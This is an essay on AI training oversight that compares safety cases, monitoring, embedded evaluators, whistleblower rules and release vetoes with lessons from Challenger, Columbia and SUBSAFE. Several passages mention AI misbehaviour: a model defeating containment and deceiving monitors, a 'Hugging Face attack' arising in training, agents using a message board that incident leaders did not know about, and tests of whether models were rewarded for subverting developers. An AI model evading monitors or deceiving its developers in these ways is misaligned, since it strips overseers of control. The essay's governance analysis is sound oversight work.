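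A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence a reader can check. For example, the claim that Challenger's field joints would hold at 31°F depends on the primary O-ring sealing in time or the secondary sealing behind it. For the primary, Mulloy could cite laboratory tests at 30°F, but none used a complete joint with putty. NASA had treated the secondary as an unreliable backup in its own documents since 1982. Writing the argument out this way makes the gaps hard to miss, and an engineer could point to them without predicting a failure.

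In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring documents of this kind for frontier reinforcement learning. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, explains that the argument must cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it in real time. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set period, the run pauses automatically. A discovery that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every run that relied on the argument.

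This last provision is much better than NASA's practice in 1985. When erosion on mission 51-B far exceeded the predicted maximum, Mulloy's team kept the analysis for the field joint and went on flying. Under a rule like OpenAI's, they would have had to stop every flight that depended on that analysis.

According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI extended the idea in November, when it described safety cases as one of its new processes for managing models.

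Reviewers of such a document should check whether the safeguards it relies on could fail together. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting something harmful, containment has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and so does monitoring. If the three are independent, the chance of all three happening is one in a million. But a model skilled enough to defeat the containment may also be skilled enough to deceive the monitors, and in the worst case the combined chance is close to 1 in 100. Challenger's joint had the same weakness, because the bending metal that opened the gap at the primary O-ring also threatened the secondary.

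### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argues that they invite confirmation bias, because staff assigned to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Kilminster's handwritten rationale was a very short argument of this kind, supporting the launch of Challenger despite inconclusive temperature data.

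The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 partly supports her objection. A page from the MIT Energy Initiative reports that the accident inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. The inquiry described a "culture of paper safety", in which people worked on documents at the expense of making the aircraft safer.

Safety engineers disagree about how general the problem is. In a mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor summarises Leveson as claiming that people wrongly conclude a system is safe more often under a safety-case regime than under one that requires specific precautions and checks that they are in place. He was prepared to believe this of the American oil industry but doubted that confirmation bias explained it. According to another message in the discussion, assessors work in much the same way under both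 regimes, and some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment in each.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins review the arguments for and against safety cases. They reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

OpenAI's guidelines include a partial answer. Once the safety case is complete, someone else must look for flaws in it, assess the risk independently, and write a dissenting report. The team responsible for the training run must then reply. Having such a critic is better than having none, and Boisjoly would have suited the job. However, the critic works for the same company, and the team can answer every point in writing without changing the run.

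Leveson's comparison suggests that a more dependable remedy is to require some precautions whatever a developer argues in its safety case. An inspector could easily check, for example, that the developer trains its model without internet access and monitors every use of tools. Fixed rules wouldn't cover dangers that nobody had foreseen, so developers would still need a safety case for those.

Westover argues, more fundamentally, that nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them for approval. This would probably lead to "safetywashing", in which dangerous work continues with official endorsement. Westover would prefer to slow AI research immediately, for instance by banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research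 and development, and to develop better ways of assessing risk in the meantime.

If Westover is right, placing the full burden on developers amounts to a ban on the most capable models, at least for some years. A government could choose such a ban, but it should do so deliberately, not by demanding a proof that it knows nobody can supply. Nor should it accept a weak argument merely because no stronger one exists. Under this burden of proof, a developer must wait if an auditor finds its argument badly flawed, even though the flaws don't show that the model is dangerous.

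### The costs of delay

If a model would speed up the search for a treatment, delaying its release will also cause some patients to die who would otherwise have lived. These patients are harder to identify than the victims of an accident, so officials who are blamed only for accidents will tend to be too cautious. The decision rule includes these deaths in the cost of delay. If they raise the cost of a month's delay from $200 million to $2 billion, the acceptable risk in the earlier example rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

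Precautions also take resources from useful work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Competition strengthens the argument for releasing. Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance of causing the $200 billion harm. The expected loss is $400 million, so a delay costing $200 million is worthwhile. Now suppose that, if the developer waits, a less careful rival will release a model with a 1 in 600 chance of causing the same harm. Waiting then lowers the overall risk by only 1 in 3,000, which is worth about $67 million. That is less than the delay costs, so the careful developer should release. Westover, who wants a slower pace, concedes that too long a pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

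This reasoning is valid, but it depends on what the rival would do. Each company can make the same calculation about the others, and if all of them do, they will all release models that none would have released without competitors. A rival's progress also depends on the leader's. Westover argues that much Chinese progress follows American work closely, so an American slowdown would slow China too. He also argues that the United States has a lead of several months that it could use to work on safety.

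An accident also causes delay. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two years after Challenger and again after Columbia. A developer that rushes a model to patients or customers could lose far more time than it saved if the model does serious harm and the authorities shut it down.

Common rules would remove part of the competitive disadvantage of waiting. OpenAI cited what it lost by pausing in September as a reason for industry-wide standards, under which one company's caution would not give another an advantage. Such standards work only if someone can check that the other companies are complying. Until that is possible, a developer that cites a rival as its reason for releasing a model should have to support that claim as carefully as its claims about its own model. It should show that the rival's model is coming and that delaying its own release would not make people safer.

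## Who can object and who can stop a release

A burden of proof works only if someone can object that the developer has not met it and the objection can change the decision. In January 1986 nobody had both the information and the power. Thiokol's engineers knew about the cold joint but could not stop the launch, and their objection never reached Moore, who could have stopped it.

### Four ways an objection fails

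An objection can fail at four points between the person who has the doubt and the final decision:

- Nobody voices it. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal to photograph Columbia wrong, but did not send it to the managers responsible.
- Somebody voices it too vaguely. Rockwell told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch with ice on the pad, but never said "no-go".
- Nobody passes it upward. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships and left out the O-rings.
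- The person in charge hears it and goes ahead. Griffin launched Discovery in 2006 over two recorded "no-go" votes.

During Columbia's last mission, engineers at Johnson and Langley e-mailed each other about the foam strike and what they wanted to do about it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, none of these e-mails reached the Mission Management Team. People in the team's meetings felt they should speak only when the discussion turned to their own specialty, and then be brief. Some engineers used a simulator after hours to test whether Columbia could land with burst tyres. The Board took the timing as a sign that they were reluctant to raise the concern openly.

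People can also miss an objection in a presentation they have all seen. The engineers' main slide on the foam strike had a reassuring-sounding headline that test data indicated "conservatism". The slide mentioned only in its bottom lines that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests. Tufte, who had also criticised the Challenger charts, suggested that the headline should have called the models irrelevant. The Board was surprised at how often NASA gave it slides instead of technical reports.

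### What a unanimous poll proves

The strength of a unanimous "go" vote as evidence depends on where the voters got their information. Suppose that one vehicle in ten has a serious fault and that ten people vote. Nobody objects to a sound vehicle. If there is a fault, each voter has a 30 per cent chance of knowing about it and saying "no-go".

If the ten voters learn about faults independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of missing or ignoring a real one, the chance that all ten do so is 0.7^10, or 2.8 per cent. A unanimous "go" then cuts the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

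If all ten rely on the same briefing, and it has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning the fault, a faulty vehicle gets a unanimous "go" 70 per cent of the time. The poll then lowers the probability of a fault only to about 7 per cent, because the ten votes provide no more evidence than one would. The review that cleared Challenger on 15 January was like this, because its papers did not mention the O-ring problem.

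A unanimous "go" is also weaker evidence of safety when some voters are afraid to object. If voters learn about faults independently but only half of those who know of a fault are willing to speak, the probability of a fault after a unanimous "go" is about 2 per cent, roughly seven times as high as when everyone who knows speaks.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought a leader who hears unanimous agreement should play devil's advocate. The Artemis II poll was more informative than most, at least about the heat shield, because the people who answered "go" had heard the case against flying months before the poll.

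### Matching the remedy to the failure

The best remedy for silence and vagueness is to ask each party by name, accept only "go" or "no-go" as an answer, and treat a lack of data as "no-go". Under that rule, Rockwell's statement about the ice would have stopped the countdown, and someone would have had to ask Boisjoly for his view. The rule might also have helped the testers who felt in 2025 that GPT-4o was slightly off. To keep vague unease from blocking every release, a developer could ask anyone who answers "no-go" to name the test that would change their mind.

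Putting an objection in writing helps it reach senior managers intact, because the objector chooses the words and managers can forward the whole document. In the Navy's reactor program, contractors make their recommendations in formal reports that other experts have reviewed, and slides are not a substitute. The contractors also try to recommend what the technical evidence supports, even if headquarters would prefer something else. In 1986, Thiokol's managers gave way to what NASA preferred.

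Direct access to the person who decides solves the same problem more quickly. The engineers assessing Columbia's damage had little direct connection to the Mission Management Team, and the Board called this the most compelling reason for the poor communication. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board that agents were using, although staff had seen it.

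People also need protection from retaliation to speak up. NASA had an anonymous reporting system when Columbia flew, and it told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Board concluded that this was not true in practice. Shuttle staff seldom used the program's hazard reports, and managers sometimes disregarded people who called a "time out".

None of these remedies would have changed the decision in 2006, because Griffin had already heard the objections. Requiring written reasons makes it harder to overrule objectors carelessly, and an appeal brings in a second decision-maker. To stop a release, an objector also needs someone with the authority to refuse it.

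### Reporting channels and whistleblower law

Both AI companies give their staff a way to report breaches of their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the policy or how the company carries it out. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, promised to protect them from retaliation, and let them go to the board if the complaint was about that officer.

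These channels are more useful to someone who thinks a colleague has broken a rule than to someone who thinks the company has followed its rules and is about to release a dangerous model anyway. Boisjoly's objection was of the second kind, since no launch criterion covered the temperature of the joint.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes somewhat further. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they can report it even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and tell officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. A similar duty at NASA to inform senior officials would have made it harder for Marshall to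 keep the O-ring constraint from Moore.

However, the law protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate. It does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It also may not cover an engineer whose unit does not handle safety, even if she notices the fault.

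### The dismissals at OpenAI

The gap concerning outside evaluators mattered within weeks of the companies' promise to invite more of them in. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking its intellectual property.

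OpenAI says its dismissal of three safety researchers had nothing to do with their raising concerns. According to its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in public. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company was not more specific. The researchers had written to OpenAI's oversight groups, and they said they feared that former colleagues would stop speaking openly.

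Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers have an interest in calling themselves whistleblowers, and OpenAI has an interest in denying it. A company may also have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets and to keep the details private.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage its remaining staff. An employee who does not know which messages to METR broke the rules is safest sending none. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a precise rule on what staff may tell approved evaluators, without discussing anyone's case.

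Thiokol also caused suspicion of this kind when it reassigned McDonald and Boisjoly after they had testified to the Presidential Commission. Rogers publicly criticised the company. The commission was watching how the two engineers were treated, and few employees at an AI company can count on similar outside attention.

### Who pays, who sets the rules and who can refuse

For an objection that the decider has heard and rejected, the important question is who else can refuse. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's criteria for an independent technical authority give four questions to ask about any body that reviews an AI model:

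| Reviewing body | Who pays? | Who owns the requirements? | Who grants exceptions? | Who can say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive; the board can reverse the decision |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic pays its first evaluator; some nonprofits may use their own funds | The developer | The developer | The developer; evaluators can publish findings |
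| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company makes its own arrangements | The companies, which will meet to set standards | Each company | The company; its board committee must see that problems are fixed |
| European Commission | The public | EU legislators | The Commission decides when to enforce | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California courts | The public | State legislators and courts | A judge | A judge, after someone sues |

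OpenAI's advisory group would fail all four of the Board's tests. Its members also serve one-year terms at the discretion of the leaders they advise. The director of the Navy's reactor program serves at least eight years, and a term that long makes it much easier for the director to give an unwelcome answer.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of protection that the September 2026 accord asks for: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. A company that followed the accord would be better protected than the shuttle program was in 1986, but the accord is one page long and voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common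 auditor and no single method of testing. A company could therefore choose its own auditor and testing method.

US policy may still change. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, and in October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The group has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities.

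Under California's SB 813, as its author proposed it in 2025, the attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer that chose to be certified would gain some protection in lawsuits. If the reviewer refused certification, the developer would lose that protection but could still release the model. This would give the reviewer some influence, though perhaps not enough over a company that expects large profits and few lawsuits.

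The European Commission has the strongest formal power in the table. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect in August 2026. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it is more likely to recall one than to prevent its launch.

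Courts usually intervene even later. On 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack, California sued OpenAI over it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. If the state wins, the judge could impose conditions that OpenAI cannot waive, which none of the voluntary arrangements can do.

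### What the embedded evaluators can do

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in evaluators with the kind of access an employee has. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued for such access later that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo pointed out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which came from earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

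OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

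He welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

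Apollo's publishing terms with OpenAI are better in some ways than earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can now ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

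The rule on conversations is more troubling. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Suppose an evaluator had been at Thiokol in January 1986 under these terms, and Boisjoly had told her that the engineers opposed the launch. She could not have published this unless his managers confirmed it or she found the documents. She would also have had only one night to get that evidence, whereas Apollo's work will take months.

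At Anthropic, the main question is whether evaluators are financially independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, which would rule out Accenture. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

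In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation programs may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. None of the published terms gives an evaluator a vote on a release.

### Competition as an obstacle

The most common argument against copying NASA's reforms is that NASA is a single public agency, while AI companies compete. If one company gives an outsider the power to stop its releases and the others do not, it may fall behind them. An evaluator that depends on fees from the few frontier developers could also lose a large share of its income if it upsets one of them. Developers also have a legitimate reason to limit what an evaluator sees, because it may work with their competitors. METR, for example, works with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

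*Organizational Risks*, part of an overview of catastrophic AI risks, points out that Challenger was lost even though the space race had largely faded by 1986. This slightly understates the competitive pressure on NASA, since Congress had pressed it to offer launches at competitive prices. But the accident does show that an organisation without urgent rivals can still convince itself to go ahead with a bad launch. Slowing the race between AI companies would therefore not remove the need for independent reviewers.

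A reviewer can serve an industry without taking its money. The Aerospace Corporation, which is funded by the government, checks privately built rockets for the US Air Force. It follows each rocket from the design requirements to the analysis after the flight, and before launch it sends the Air Force a formal letter verifying that the vehicle is ready. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered it uniquely free of schedule and cost pressure. A similar organization could examine every frontier developer's models under the same rules, so no company would fall behind by accepting review. Governments would have to pay for it and require companies to take part, and the White House accord does neither.

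### Expertise and access

Outside reviewers often know less than the people they review. Six people cannot learn everything about how OpenAI trains a model in four months. Most of the best AI researchers work for the developers, which pay far more than a nonprofit can, and a new model may need testing methods that outsiders have not yet seen.

The Aerospace Corporation shows what it takes to close that gap. At the time of the Columbia report, it had its own laboratories and about 2,200 technical staff, seven in ten with a master's degree or doctorate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem for AI evaluators was, as always, money, and that they needed a viable business model.

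A reviewer can know less than the developer, though, if the developer must prove its case. The reviewer then only has to judge whether the evidence supports each claim, and any claim it cannot check would count as unproven. Under this rule, Apollo's right to publish the questions it could not assess would be much more powerful, because every restriction on its access would weaken OpenAI's case for release.

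### Whether a veto spreads responsibility

A veto can also make people less careful. When several parties have to approve a launch, each may assume that another has looked harder. Lucas accepted in 1986 that others had resolved the O-ring dispute, and the fax he saw appeared to confirm it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that nobody was accountable for readiness reviews even though everyone signed them. It also drew on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which extra layers of protection make a system more complex and can create new ways for it to fail. The Board considered the proposal to give a safety body one of "three keys" to the launch imperfect too.

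The objection is sound if every party signs the same statement, but weaker if each certifies something different. A reviewer could certify that the evidence shows a model cannot leave its test environment, while the chief executive certifies that the benefits of using it justify the remaining risk. The chief executive would need the reviewer's signature but could not use it as an excuse if the benefits turned out to be small or the danger came from something other than the model leaving that environment.

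The Navy's reactor program divides the work roughly this way. Its engineers are responsible for safety themselves and do not leave it to a separate oversight office.

### SUBSAFE and its limits

The Navy also has the clearest working example of an independent veto. It created SUBSAFE, its program for preventing submarines from flooding, two months after the USS Thresher sank in 1963. The program's requirements are clear and achievable, and the Navy grants few waivers. An organisation separate from the program managers checks compliance, and tight budgets have relatively little effect on its work.

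The Navy could refuse to certify a submarine and still let it sail, with limits on how deep it could go and how it could manoeuvre until it was recertified. An AI reviewer could also refuse in part, for example by allowing a model to answer questions but not to use tools on the internet. That would make it easier to say no, because the developer would not lose the whole product.

SUBSAFE is also relevant to the argument about competition, because the Navy accepted these limits during the Cold War, when it faced a rival far more dangerous than another AI company. But the USS Scorpion had not been certified when it was lost in 1968, and *Reflections on safety* blames schedule pressure and a weak commitment to the new program. According to the same essay, no certified submarine has been lost since 1963.

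That record is impressive, but it does not prove that the veto was responsible. The Navy never established why the Scorpion sank, so certification might not have saved it. The Navy also trained its crews and engineers extensively on the lessons of both losses, which may explain part of the improvement.

The Navy could also accept delays that a company often cannot. It could keep a submarine in shallow water for six months without losing customers, and it did not need investors to pay for the next one. Only a rule that binds every developer would put AI companies in a similar position.

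The other limit is technical. SUBSAFE inspectors check a submarine against fixed requirements, so they do not have to estimate the probability that it will sink. An inspector can check some AI precautions the same way, such as whether a training cluster has a route to the internet or whether an alarm stops a run within 30 minutes. Nobody has written a comparable requirement for whether a model will stay within its instructions, so even a reviewer with a veto would have to rely on judgment to decide that.
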